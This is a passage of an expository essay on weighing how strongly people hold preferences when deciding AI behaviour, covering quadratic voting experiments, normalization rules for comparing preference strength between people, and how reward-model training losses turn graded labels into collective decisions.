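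Cavaillé and colleagues ran the same check on gun ownership, on race and affirmative action, and on low pay and the minimum wage. In all five cases, quadratic votes were more strongly linked to people's circumstances than answers on the plain scale were. Compared with the scale plus importance, quadratic votes had a clearly stronger link only for gun ownership.

A developer could run a similar check on medication warnings by asking participants how often they take medicines. If the daily users among the 40 opponents cast eight votes each and the others cast two, the developer would know that most of the opposing votes came from people who encounter the warnings regularly. If all 40 cast about the same number, the objection would look more like a matter of principle, a difference the vote total alone would not show.

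The researchers recommend quadratic voting mainly for highly politicized issues, where party loyalty may lead people to choose the strongest answer however strongly they feel. For other issues, they think it might be enough to ask people how important the issue is to them. Few people have a party line to follow on medication warnings, so quadratic voting might add little to a consultation about them.

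### Time, effort and budget size

Quadratic voting took about two minutes longer than the plain scale, mostly because participants had to watch a 90-second video explaining it. About 6% of the quadratic group dropped out, compared with 1–2% of the other groups. Including duplicate entries, the researchers lost 10% of the quadratic responses and 4% of the others. They suspect that technical problems caused some of these losses, since participants had to switch between two websites. None of the traits they measured predicted who would drop out.

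The mental effort could also affect the answers of people who stay. Cavaillé and colleagues worry that some participants find the task too demanding and take shortcuts. Others may want to cast more votes than the budget allows and choose at random which issue to cut. But the researchers also cite their own working paper as evidence that answers improved among people whose highest qualification was a high school degree. That would be surprising if the method were simply too hard for people with less education.

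Quadratic voting may work better with a larger budget. In *I can show what I really like* (2021), Cheng and colleagues ran two randomized experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The aim, according to the research group's own account (Crowd Dynamics Lab, 2022), was to adapt quadratic voting from elections to surveys about related options. One experiment compared survey answers with donations. Quadratic voting matched the donations better than a rating scale did, and medium and large budgets did better than small ones. The result on budgets fits the theory, since a larger budget loses less to rounding.

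Casella and Sanchez also tried to reduce the effort, by simplifying the voting scheme for their California survey so that it needed no training video. Public consultations face the same difficulty. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a pilot in which people voted on local spending proposals. The organizers concluded that online quadratic voting can be secure and practical for local government, and that making the process easy to access and understand matters most.

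### More revisions and leftover credits

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier survey, from February 2016, that compared quadratic voting with a seven-point scale. It also used ten American policy issues and 100 credits. The survey was finished by 1,095 people who used the scale (a 68% completion rate), 1,048 who used quadratic voting (65%) and 1,055 who used the scale followed by quadratic voting (65%). It therefore had little of the extra dropout that Cavaillé and colleagues found.

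| Measure | Seven-point scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Changes to earlier answers | 1 | 5 |
| Share of issues revised | 8% | 35% |
| Participants' rating of the survey, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Quarfoot and colleagues interpret the extra revisions as a sign of more careful thought. Some probably did reflect it, but a budget also forces revisions, because someone who spends 90 credits on the first few issues has to remove votes before supporting another one strongly. The researchers also note that quadratic votes were closer to a bell curve, while answers on the scale often piled up at the ends. The quadratic rule partly explains this difference, because 100 credits are enough for seven votes on at most two issues.

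The more convincing evidence comes from people who used both formats. One participant chose the strongest answer on the scale for every issue except deportation. When voting with credits, the same person put more votes on guns, health care, abortion and the fight against ISIS, and fewer on the minimum wage and programs for the poor. A developer choosing between these issues could learn that person's priorities from the votes but not from the scale.

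Quarfoot and colleagues also asked people which issues they wanted more information about so that they could take action. They counted an answer as strong if it was at the end of the seven-point scale or had at least three quadratic votes. People with strong support for a policy asked for information about it 42.3% of the time on the scale and 42.8% of the time with quadratic voting, so the formats were equally good at separating strong support from moderate opinions. Quadratic voting's advantage appeared within the strong group, where people who cast four or more votes asked for information more often than people who cast three. This is a weaker test than the one in 2018, because ticking a box for more information takes much less commitment than giving up part of a $100 prize.

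Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, a flaw in the data that matters for close votes. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some people spent their last few credits on issues they were neutral about. Under quadratic voting, a single credit is enough for the first vote on an issue.

In the medication example, suppose the 60 don't care about the warning, but each has one credit left and uses it to vote for the warning. Their 60 credits produce 60 votes, as many as six opponents could cast with 600 credits. If the 40 opponents care more about other questions and cast only one vote each against the warning, A wins by 60 to 40, but if they cast two each, B wins by 80 to 60. Letting people cast fractions of a vote or save unused credits, as Quarfoot and colleagues suggest, would reduce the influence of votes cast only to use up leftover credits.

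### Stereotypes in generated images

Inclusive.AI, an online platform for group decisions about AI, has hosted two trials of quadratic voting. For the first, reported in *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, including people with visual impairments and people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Participants looked at an image that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had made for the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They discussed stereotypes with a chatbot and each other, then voted on four options: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add tags to the request.

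The researchers randomly assigned participants to quadratic voting or to a method they call ranked voting. They also varied the distribution of tokens, which served as voice credits. In half of the groups everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other half 20% of participants held 80% of them.

The published table, which covers 102 of the participants, shows the same favorite in all four groups, although the abstract states that different voting arrangements led to different winners. The favorite was tracking and applying preferences, which got an average of 30–34% of people's tokens. The voting method affected support for using additional information, which got about 15–16% of the tokens with quadratic voting and 25–28% with the other method.

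These averages count every participant equally, regardless of how many tokens they held, so they don't show which option won when tokens were unequal. Suppose the 100 participants in the medication example share 10,000 tokens, with 400 each for 20 people and 25 each for the other 80, and everyone spends all their tokens on the warning. If each token is a vote, B wins when at least 11 of the 20 large holders oppose the warning. With quadratic voting, a large holder has 20 votes and a small holder has 5, so B wins only when at least 14 large holders oppose it. Quadratic voting reduces a large holder's advantage from 16 times to 4 times, but the outcome still depends on who got the tokens. The winners in the image study could therefore have differed even though the same option had the highest average share.

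### Political video

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, used the same design with 114 Americans but asked a different question. Participants read GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it, and then voted on how the model should interpret such videos. The table gives the average share of tokens that participants put on each option.

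| Voting method and tokens | More specific facts | Analyze speakers' emotions | Add user feedback | Keep current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Comparison method, equal | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Comparison method, 20/80 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

"More specific facts" leads in every row, though it is almost tied with the analysis of emotions in the second row. According to the abstract, voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but these numbers do not support that for the top choice. Each group had 27–30 people, and individual shares varied widely. The largest gap in support for more facts, between 0.43 and 0.33, is about 1.4 standard errors. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take roughly 100 people per group.

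The comparison method is also unclear because it has two names. In the text it is "weighted" voting, in which people spread tokens over the options, but in the table and charts it is "ranked" voting. A ranking would give ordinal data, while spreading tokens is a linear budget like those in the earlier point schemes. The table lists shares of tokens, so a linear budget seems more likely.

Under quadratic voting, token shares also exaggerate the lead in votes. Someone who puts 43 tokens on facts and 26 on emotions casts 6.6 votes for facts and 5.1 for emotions, so facts lead by 29% in votes, compared with 65% in tokens.

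Sharma and colleagues also say that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. Their experiment could not test this because it had no group that used one person, one vote.

Both studies put a single question on the ballot, so participants could not save tokens for another subject. The ballots could therefore show how people divided their support among four options, but not how much the subject mattered to them. Testing quadratic voting as a measure of intensity would require several questions about AI behavior that share one token budget.

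### Whether people found it fair

In the image study, Sharma and colleagues found that participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than the other method, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but rated it lower for civil liberties and participatory democracy. The researchers compared the methods on 23 measures, so about one difference would look statistically significant by chance even if the methods were equally good.

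In the video study, Sharma and colleagues report that quadratic voting and equal tokens both made people less worried about unexpected outcomes. Yet the group that combined quadratic voting with unequal tokens rated the whole process highest, at an average of 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 to 3.96 in the other three groups. According to the abstract, quadratic voting strengthened people's sense of liberal democracy, but in the image study people who used it had given lower ratings for liberal democracy.

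Neither team trained a model on the votes. Some participants in both studies doubted that developers would act on the results.

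## Choosing a common unit and how much strength should count

A developer must convert reported preference strengths to a common unit before adding them up. Observation may never show which unit is correct, so the choice is partly moral. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord list three purposes a unit can have. It can estimate how strongly people feel compared with one another. It can deliberately depart from the facts, for example to stop one person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything. Or, if there are no such facts, it can be a fair basis for agreement. Proof that one person cares more than another would refute an estimate that treats them as equal, but not a unit chosen for fairness.

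### Three people, three options and five winners' lists

Most proposed rules have the same form. They divide person *i*'s scores by a number *s*ᵢ, the size of that person's unit, and add up the results:

$$\text{score}(X) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(X)}{s_i}$$

| Rule | Size of the unit, *s*ᵢ | What counts as equal between people |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1 | One point on the scale |
| Equal range | Best score minus worst score | The distance from worst option to best |
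| Equal variance | Standard deviation of the scores | The spread of the scores |
| Equal budget | Sum of the scores, counted from the worst option | The total number of points to give |
| Money | What a dollar is worth to the person | A dollar |
| Just-noticeable difference | The smallest gap the person can detect | The smallest detectable gap |

Another approach does not divide at all. It replaces the size of each gap with its position in the person's own list of gaps.

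Suppose Ana, Ben and a third participant, Cleo, rate three responses on a slider from 0 to 100. Response A adds the medication warning, B leaves it out, and C leaves it out and cuts the answer to one line.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 53 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 47 |
| C | 51 | 40 | 100 |

Their rankings alone don't produce a winner. Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B and two prefer B to A, and the Borda count is a three-way tie. The result therefore depends on the rule for comparing strengths of preference.

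| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 123 | 162 | 191 | C |
| Equal range | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.05 | A |
| Equal variance | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.64 | B |
| Equal budget of 100 points | 129 | 98 | 73 | A |
| Positions of gaps | 5 | 4 | 4 | A |

(The equal-variance scores also subtract each person's average, which changes every option's total by the same amount.)

C wins at face value because Cleo uses the whole slider while Ana and Ben stay near the middle. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range removes that advantage. Rescaling them to the same variance puts B ahead because Ana's spread is 46% of her range, compared with 41% for Ben and Cleo, so dividing by the spread shrinks her preference for A the most.

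### What speaks for each unit, and where it fails

Taking reports at face value makes sense if everybody means the same thing by the same number. It fails when people exaggerate or use the scale differently, as Cleo does. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that the incentive to exaggerate has no limit in a simplified model of RLHF. If participants' reported preferences determine how consistently their labels favor each response, a participant always gains by scaling those reports up further, so there is no best report.

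Equal range scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that adding up these scores is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. They mainly drop the part of independence that stops the group's ranking from responding to changes in preference strength. Karni and Weymark list six earlier derivations of the rule and add their own, which combines Harsanyi's axioms with an impartiality condition for cases in which two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. But "equal strength" already requires a common unit, so the condition assumes much of the comparison the rule is supposed to provide.

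Equal range also favors people who rate most responses at the extremes. Suppose one participant finds five of ten responses acceptable and five unacceptable, while another loves one, hates one and rates the other eight between 0.45 and 0.55. For any two of those eight, the first participant's ratings often differ by 1 and the second's by at most 0.1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the same objection about moral theories. Someone might be 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and give 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying. With equal range, that 1% credence would be enough to rule out a lie that would save the person's family from a murderer.

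The best argument for equal variance is the principle of equal say. We can treat a person's scores as a point in a space with one dimension for each option. Someone who gives every option the same score has no influence, and a person gains influence by moving away from flat scores. The straight-line distance from flat scores is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variance. Quadratic voting does something similar when it gives everyone's vector of score gaps the same length. But the result depends on how we measure distance. If we count only the largest single deviation, equal say means equal range instead.

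A separate argument for equal variance is that it follows from equalizing how much people expect to gain from slightly more influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best rule of its kind. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who worked with them on the problem, calls the search for a rule a failure "in a certain sense" because none clearly stood out.

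A practical flaw of equal variance is that its result depends on how many similar options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of C, the last-place option, and all three participants score it exactly as they scored C. The copy changes everyone's standard deviation and switches the winner from B to A, although a copy of the last-place option should not matter. Someone could therefore manipulate a consultation by submitting the same proposal in slightly different words.

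Sen suggested a version of the equal budget to show that equal range was not uniquely fair. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their scores add up to 1, which treats mirror-image preferences differently. With ten options, a person who loves one and dislikes the other nine equally gives the favorite 1 and the rest 0, so the gap between best and worst is 1. A person who hates one and likes the other nine equally gives each of the nine 1/9, so the gap is only 1/9, although a single response they can't tolerate may matter just as much to them.

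Money gives every participant the same observable unit, but Pivato notes that it lets a wealthy minority buy its preferred policy. Using just-noticeable differences as the unit avoids this. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng revived the idea in 1975, and Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa later derived a sum in which each person's weight is the inverse of their just-noticeable difference.

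Researchers can measure this unit. If we define it as the gap at which someone picks the better option 75% of the time, it equals about 1.1/β in the Bradley–Terry model, where β is how reliably the person's choices follow their preferences. But using it gives more weight to people who can detect smaller differences. Suppose the 60 supporters of the warning can detect a gap of 0.01 and the 40 opponents can detect only 0.1. The supporters' gap of 0.1 is then ten steps and the opponents' gap of 0.8 is eight, so A wins by 600 to 320. A person who has spent months comparing chatbot answers for a living would outweigh several who have not, which is hard to defend in a public consultation.

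Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, avoids units by asking people only which of two gaps is larger, for example whether their preference for A over B is stronger than their preference for B over C. Each person's gaps then form a list from smallest to largest. If two people's lists have the same number of levels, the person who places a gap higher counts as preferring it more. An option's score is the highest position of any gap between it and something worse:

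$$r_i(X) = \max_Y \; \text{position}_i(X \text{ over } Y)$$

Ana's strongest preference is for A over B, followed by A over C and then C over B, so she gives A 3 points, C 1 and B 0. When everyone's steps between adjacent options are equally large, the result matches the Borda count. Otherwise, it can break ties that Borda leaves. In Gerasimou's example with four people, Borda gives three options 7 points each, while the new rule gives them 19, 16 and 15.

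Gerasimou argues that, if the lists are all we know, we have no reason to treat them unequally. The rule can still give the wrong answer when we know more. In another of his examples, utilities are comparable by assumption, and one person prefers *a* to *b* by 15 and another by 13. The gap of 15 is the smallest on the first person's list and 13 is in the middle of the second person's, so the rule gives *a* to the second person, who wants it less. Ranking gaps is also a lot of work, since ten options have 45 pairs.

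A developer also has some freedom in choosing the scale's end points. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the 0-to-1 scale as fixing a "good" option and a "bad" one, which are usually but not necessarily the best and worst. A developer could instead use experiences that most people probably mind about equally, such as losing ten minutes of work because the assistant misread a request. This would stop new ballot options from stretching the scale, but the developer would have to assume that losing ten minutes matters equally to everybody.

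Under any of these rules, a rater can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their scores. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that this is true of every rule of this kind that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. In the three-person table, Ben can overturn A's win under equal range by lowering his score for A from 53 to 45, which cuts A's total to 1.20.

### One question at a time

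With only two options, equal range gives the same result as majority rule. Each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so every gap becomes 1 and A wins by 60 to 40 however strongly anyone feels. Equal variance, an equal budget and positions of gaps have the same effect. A developer who asks about one policy at a time and rescales each question separately therefore discards the preference strengths they collected.

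Adding an option that nobody wants can make differences in preference strength count again. If the ballot also lists D, the refusal that both camps like least, the gap between A and B under equal range is 0.1 for the 60 and 0.8 for the 40, so B now wins by 32 to 6.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call rescaling within each decision "narrow" and rescaling across all decisions "broad". They prove that every narrow rule of this kind can produce cycles. In the three-person table, for example, if we compare the responses two at a time and rescale each time, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. A broad rule avoids this by giving each person one unit for all the questions they might face.

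For example, the earlier gaps on the warning, tone and emoji were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 for the 60, an average of 0.15, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for the 40, an average of 0.4. Dividing each group's gap on the warning by its average and multiplying by the group's size gives A 40 and B 80, so B wins. A broad rule lets people care more about some questions than others, but not more about everything. It requires a list of the questions that might come up, and in a consultation the developer usually writes that list.

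### The intense minority

All these rules assume that strength should count. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked what should happen when a minority prefers its option much more strongly than the majority prefers the alternative. He doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably pick out such cases. Giving each state the same number of senators, for example, protects people based on where they live, regardless of how much they care.

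*Voting Squared* (2015), whose authors had founded a company to sell quadratic voting, traces the problem back to ancient times and discusses the attractions of supermajority rule. Requiring two-thirds support would block the medication warning, which has only 60%, but it would do so even if the 40 opponents hardly cared. A supermajority rule protects whatever is already in place, so if the assistant already gave the warning, the same rule would keep it however strongly the 40 objected.

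Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule that ignores how strongly people feel can lose nearly all the available welfare. They study a procedure that answers each question by picking a participant at random and following that person's choice. In their model, RLHF has the same effect on average when people always choose what they prefer and each person has the same influence on every question. The worst cases are those Dahl described, where a small group feels strongly and a large group leans slightly the other way.

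Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The random procedure lost only a limited share of the possible welfare. This suggests that minorities with intense preferences may be less common in practice than in examples like the medication warning. But the researchers estimated strength by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, and added up the results. In effect they used just-noticeable differences as the unit, so someone who cared a great deal but chose carelessly would look indifferent.

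### The case for counting people equally

One argument for one person, one vote is that a vote expresses a person's equal standing rather than the size of their stake. On this view, the 60 are entitled to win because they are as much members of the public as the 40, and it would be insulting to tell them that their opinions count for an eighth as much because they hold them calmly. Counting strength also rewards people for working themselves up, so a group that spent a year becoming furious about medication warnings would gain influence. Pivato mentions the idea that people are partly responsible for their preferences, for instance if they deliberately cultivate expensive tastes.

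Critics of quadratic voting also argue from wealth. When people buy votes with money, the method does better than majority rule if wealth is unrelated to opinion, but it can do worse if rich and poor are on opposite sides. Suppose the 60 are poorer, so that a dollar is worth five times as much to them as to the 40, and each of the 60 has a gap of 1 instead of 0.1. A is then better on summed gaps, by 60 to 32, and wins an ordinary vote. In quadratic voting with money, the 60 buy only a fifth as many votes for the same strength of preference, so B wins by 32 to 12.

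The same critics argue that a decision must be legitimate as well as efficient, which requires that people have been consulted and have had equal opportunities to influence it. Selling votes in an unequal society is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Equal voice credits address the complaint about wealth and may also provide equal opportunity, since everyone gets the same budget and decides where to spend it.

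But using credits doesn't remove every objection to trading influence. *Impartiality and democracy* notes that philosophers have mostly debated votes sold for money, while economists have moved on to credit schemes such as quadratic voting and storable votes. The paper objects to political exchange on grounds of impartiality. If voters ought to judge each rule by whether it is good for everyone, it seems wrong to give up influence on one rule to get one's way on another. This objection is stronger for rules about safety than for rules about tone, where people may reasonably vote for what they like.

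The best reply to all these arguments is that a vote also compares strength of preference between people. If a supporter has a gap of 0.1 and an opponent has a gap of 0.8, a vote gives them the same influence, so each unit of the supporter's strength counts eight times as much as the opponent's. Someone can defend that weighting on grounds of equal standing, but it still depends on a comparison between people. Majority rule can also leave the same people on the losing side of every question, including the few they care about most, which is hard to reconcile with respect for their equal standing.

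Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a compromise that limits how much anyone can lose. The developer maximizes total utility on the condition that nobody's result falls below a floor. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it:

$$\text{maximize} \sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)\, U_i$$

Here *w*ᵢ is a person's ordinary weight and *η*ᵢ is the extra weight, which is zero for anyone safely above the floor. One version limits each person's loss to a fixed share of the most that person could have gained. Setting this floor does not require comparing people, but adding up the utilities still does. Floors can substantially reduce total utility. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, the reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, and accommodating them made everyone else worse off. With a single yes/no rule, the only way to share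 the loss may be to vary the response at random, but a medication warning that appears in only some answers would probably satisfy no one.

### Strong wishes and urgent claims

In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon distinguished how much a person wants something from how strong a claim they have on others for help getting it. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Other people still have more reason to help him eat than to help him build. Urgency, Scanlon's term for the strength of such a claim, depends on what is at stake for the person by standards that others can accept, and not only on the person's own ranking.

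A claim can also be urgent when the preference is weak. Someone who doesn't know that their two medicines interact dangerously may report hardly caring about a warning. Measuring strength more precisely would not help, because the person has honestly reported an uninformed preference. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, lists alternatives to stated preferences, including the preferences people would have if they were perfectly informed and "laundered" preferences, which leave out repugnant ones such as sadism. Both let someone else help decide what the participant's preference should be.

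One objection to weighing preferences by urgency is that it is paternalistic. If a developer may overrule a strong preference because the claim behind it isn't urgent, it can overrule almost anything it dislikes. The developer can partly address this by using urgency only for harms that nearly everyone recognizes, such as poisoning, and using reported strength for matters of taste.

Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting preferences about how other people live is a form of double counting. If Ben wants no warnings for himself and Cleo also wants Ben to have none, adding both preferences gives Ben's side the weight of two people in a matter that concerns only him. The argument is weaker for AI systems whose answers affect people outside the conversation. Someone who objects to an assistant helping strangers write threatening messages is also expressing a preference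 about their own life, since they might receive one.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that adding up preferences may not reflect either welfare or what is morally acceptable. They would have the people concerned negotiate standards suited to a system's role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Those people would discuss the view that an assistant shouldn't lecture adults as a reason instead of adding it to a total. This is attractive for the 35 opponents who never take medicine. But people can still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, and the developer then has to return to some form of counting.

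A developer can at least distinguish people affected by a rule from people who hold strong views about it. Suppose 12 of the 60 supporters take medicines that could interact, and 5 of the 40 opponents take medicines every day.

| Participants | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Affected by the rule | 12 people, 1.2 | 5 people, 4 |
| View about the rule only | 48 people, 4.8 | 35 people, 28 |

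B leads in both rows, but most of its lead comes from people whose own answers would hardly change. If the developer counts only those affected, A wins when each unit of reported strength about the risk of a dangerous interaction gets more than 3.3 times the weight of a unit about the annoyance of reading a warning. Many people would find that weighting reasonable. If the developer had counted everyone equally by reported strength, it would not have seen that the result could depend on this weighting.

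### Keeping what holds for every plausible weight

A developer who can't justify one exact exchange rate may still be able to rule out extreme ones. Sen proposed this approach in 1970 and called it partial comparability. Pivato's 2010 paper recounts Sen's example of the emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. Nobody can say exactly how his pleasure compares with one Roman's misery, but at any sensible rate the other Romans' combined losses outweigh it.

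In Sen's model, the developer chooses a set *W* of admissible weights instead of a single list. Option X is better than option Y only if it has the larger weighted total for every list of weights in the set:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(u_i(X) - u_i(Y)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W$$

If *W* contains a single list of weights, the rule ranks every pair of options. If *W* contains every possible list of positive weights, the rule can rank one option above another only when nobody prefers the other. If *W* is between these extremes, the rule ranks some pairs but not others.

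Pivato starts from rough comparisons between people instead of from weights. His model keeps each person's own ranking and compares two people only where the difference is clear. The remaining gaps may exist because we don't know the true comparison or because there isn't one. This matters for a developer's budget, because better surveys can narrow the gaps only if a true comparison exists.

For the medication warning, suppose one unit of strength reported by the 60 is worth *k* units reported by the 40. As before, B wins unless *k* is greater than 32/6, or about 5.3. We can do the same calculation for tone and emoji, using the gaps above and supposing that the 60 want a friendly tone and emoji while the 40 want neither.

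| Question | Total for the 60 | Total for the 40 | *k* from ½ to 2 | *k* from ⅓ to 3 | *k* from 1/10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication warning | 6*k* | 32 | Leave it out | Leave it out | Undecided |
| Tone | 18*k* | 8 | Friendly | Undecided | Undecided |
| Emoji | 3*k* | 8 | None | Undecided | Undecided |

The result for the warning is the most robust of the three, even though it overturns a 60 to 40 majority. The friendly tone has both the majority and the larger face-value total, but it loses if *k* is below 0.44.

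The range for *k* depends on how errors are spread across people. If each person's report could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the worst case for B is that all 60 supporters understated their strength and all 40 opponents overstated theirs. B still wins, 16 to 12, and would keep winning up to a factor of about 2.3. Errors this one-sided are unlikely if how people use the scale is unrelated to their opinions, because the errors would mostly average out, but they are quite possible if one side ran a campaign.

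Moral disagreement can widen the range further. Taking ratings at face value sets *k* at 1, while one person, one vote sets it at 8. A developer who considers both defensible has to report the warning as undecided, because 5.3 lies between them. Choosing the range is therefore also a moral judgment, and the case for publishing an exchange rate in advance applies to the range too.

Averaging over the possible rates gives a definite answer, but that answer can depend on which group's unit we use. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 20. Its average is 10.1, so A's expected total is 61 against B's 32, and A wins. If we measure everything in the 60's units instead, one unit of the 40's strength is worth either 5 or 0.05, with an average of about 2.5. B's expected total is then 81 against A's 6, and B wins.

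The assistant still has to do something when the result is undecided. The developer can let users switch the warning off, keep the current behavior or hold an ordinary vote. Each fallback favors somebody. A vote favors the 60, and keeping the current behavior favors whoever wrote the existing rule.

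## Turning strengths into training data

Even after a developer has settled on a common unit, training a model on the answers can undo that decision. A reward model learns by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. When people disagree, no set of scores fits every label, so the loss determines whose labels the scores fit best. *Differential Voting* (2026) concludes that choosing a loss means choosing how to combine people's preferences, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes every such training objective as an implicit collective decision rule.

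### Four ways to write the loss

In the formulas below, *r*<sub>w</sub> is the score of the response a person prefers, *r*<sub>l</sub> is the score of the other response, *m* is the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The binary loss ignores *m*:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often use this loss even when they have graded labels, which they first reduce to "chosen" and "rejected". *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, introduced a margin:

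$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

The preferred response now has to lead by more than *m* before the loss becomes small. One set of margins Meta tried was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

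This scaled loss has the same effect as copying a "much better" label into the dataset three times and a "slightly better" label once.

Regression treats the strength as a measurement. If *s* is a signed strength, positive when the person prefers A, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_A - r_B - s)^2$$

Cardinal DPO, which fits a model to stated prices, works similarly. ResponseRank uses only the order of the strengths, so its labels don't need numbers.

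### The same 100 answers under each loss

Suppose the 60 supporters of the medication warning rate adding it (A) as slightly better, which counts as 1, and the 40 opponents rate leaving it out (B) as much better, which counts as 3. B then has the larger total, 120 to 60.

A label's pull is the rate at which its loss falls as the gap between the two scores moves in its favor. Training moves the gap until the labels on each side have the same total pull. The table shows the pulls when the two scores are equal, and the gap at which the pulls balance.

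| Loss | Pull of one "slightly better" | Pull of one "much better" | Total pull for A | Total pull for B | Fitted gap in favor of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30 | 20 | +0.41 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 44 | 38 | +0.40 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 30 | 60 | −0.69 |
| Regression | 1 | 3 | 60 | 120 | −0.60 |

The margin loss still produces the majority's answer, even though the developer collected preference strengths and used them in training. This happens because one label's pull, σ(*m* − *g*), can never exceed 1. Here *g* is the current lead of the response that the person prefers. A "slightly better" label already pulls at 0.73, so a "much better" label can pull at most about 1.4 times as hard, and the 40 would need 1.5 times to match the majority.

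Larger margins don't help the 40. Multiplying both margins by 10 raises A's lead from 0.40 to 9.3, because the 60 keep pulling until A leads by nearly 10 and the 40 are already pulling as hard as they can. Lowering the margin for weak preferences does help. If "slightly better" had a margin of 0, each of the 60 would pull at only 0.5 when the scores are equal, and B would win by about 0.48. But any label with a margin of 0 or more pulls at 0.5 or more at equal scores, so a minority of less than a third can never win a two-way contest under this loss, however strong its preferences.

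Under the scaled loss, the pull is *m*σ(−*g*), which grows in proportion to *m*. The fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals, ln(60/120). Regression gives the average signed strength, (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100. The two losses therefore pick the same winner whenever there are only two options, but the gaps they produce depend on strength in different ways. With the same 60–40 split, the scaled loss would give a gap of 0.41 whether all 100 participants had said "slightly better" or all had said "much better". Regression would give 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The scaled loss uses strength only to weight the labels, so the model doesn't learn from it how large a unanimous preference is.

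The numbers assigned to the labels also affect the result. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers had GPT-4o grade the differences between responses and gave the three grades the values 1, 3 and 10. Using those values in the scaled loss increases B's lead from 0.69 to 1.90. Filtering out weaker labels is a cruder way of assigning values. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 merged the two strongest of its four labels and dropped the rest, which would exclude the 60 completely here.

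These calculations assume that training can set the gap between A and B freely. A real reward model scores millions of responses with shared parameters, so a change that improves the fit on one question can worsen it on another. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. In this version, any rule that minimizes a loss from a broad convex class, including the binary loss, can violate Arrow's condition that the group must follow a unanimous preference, and better strength labels would not prevent this.

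### Letting the data set the steps

Developers make up the values of margins and weights. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model divides the range of possible score gaps into bands, one for each label, and learns both the boundaries and the scores from the data. If the boundaries on A's side are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, a gap of 1 falls in the band for "A slightly better". Because of random noise, people sometimes give a label from a neighboring band.

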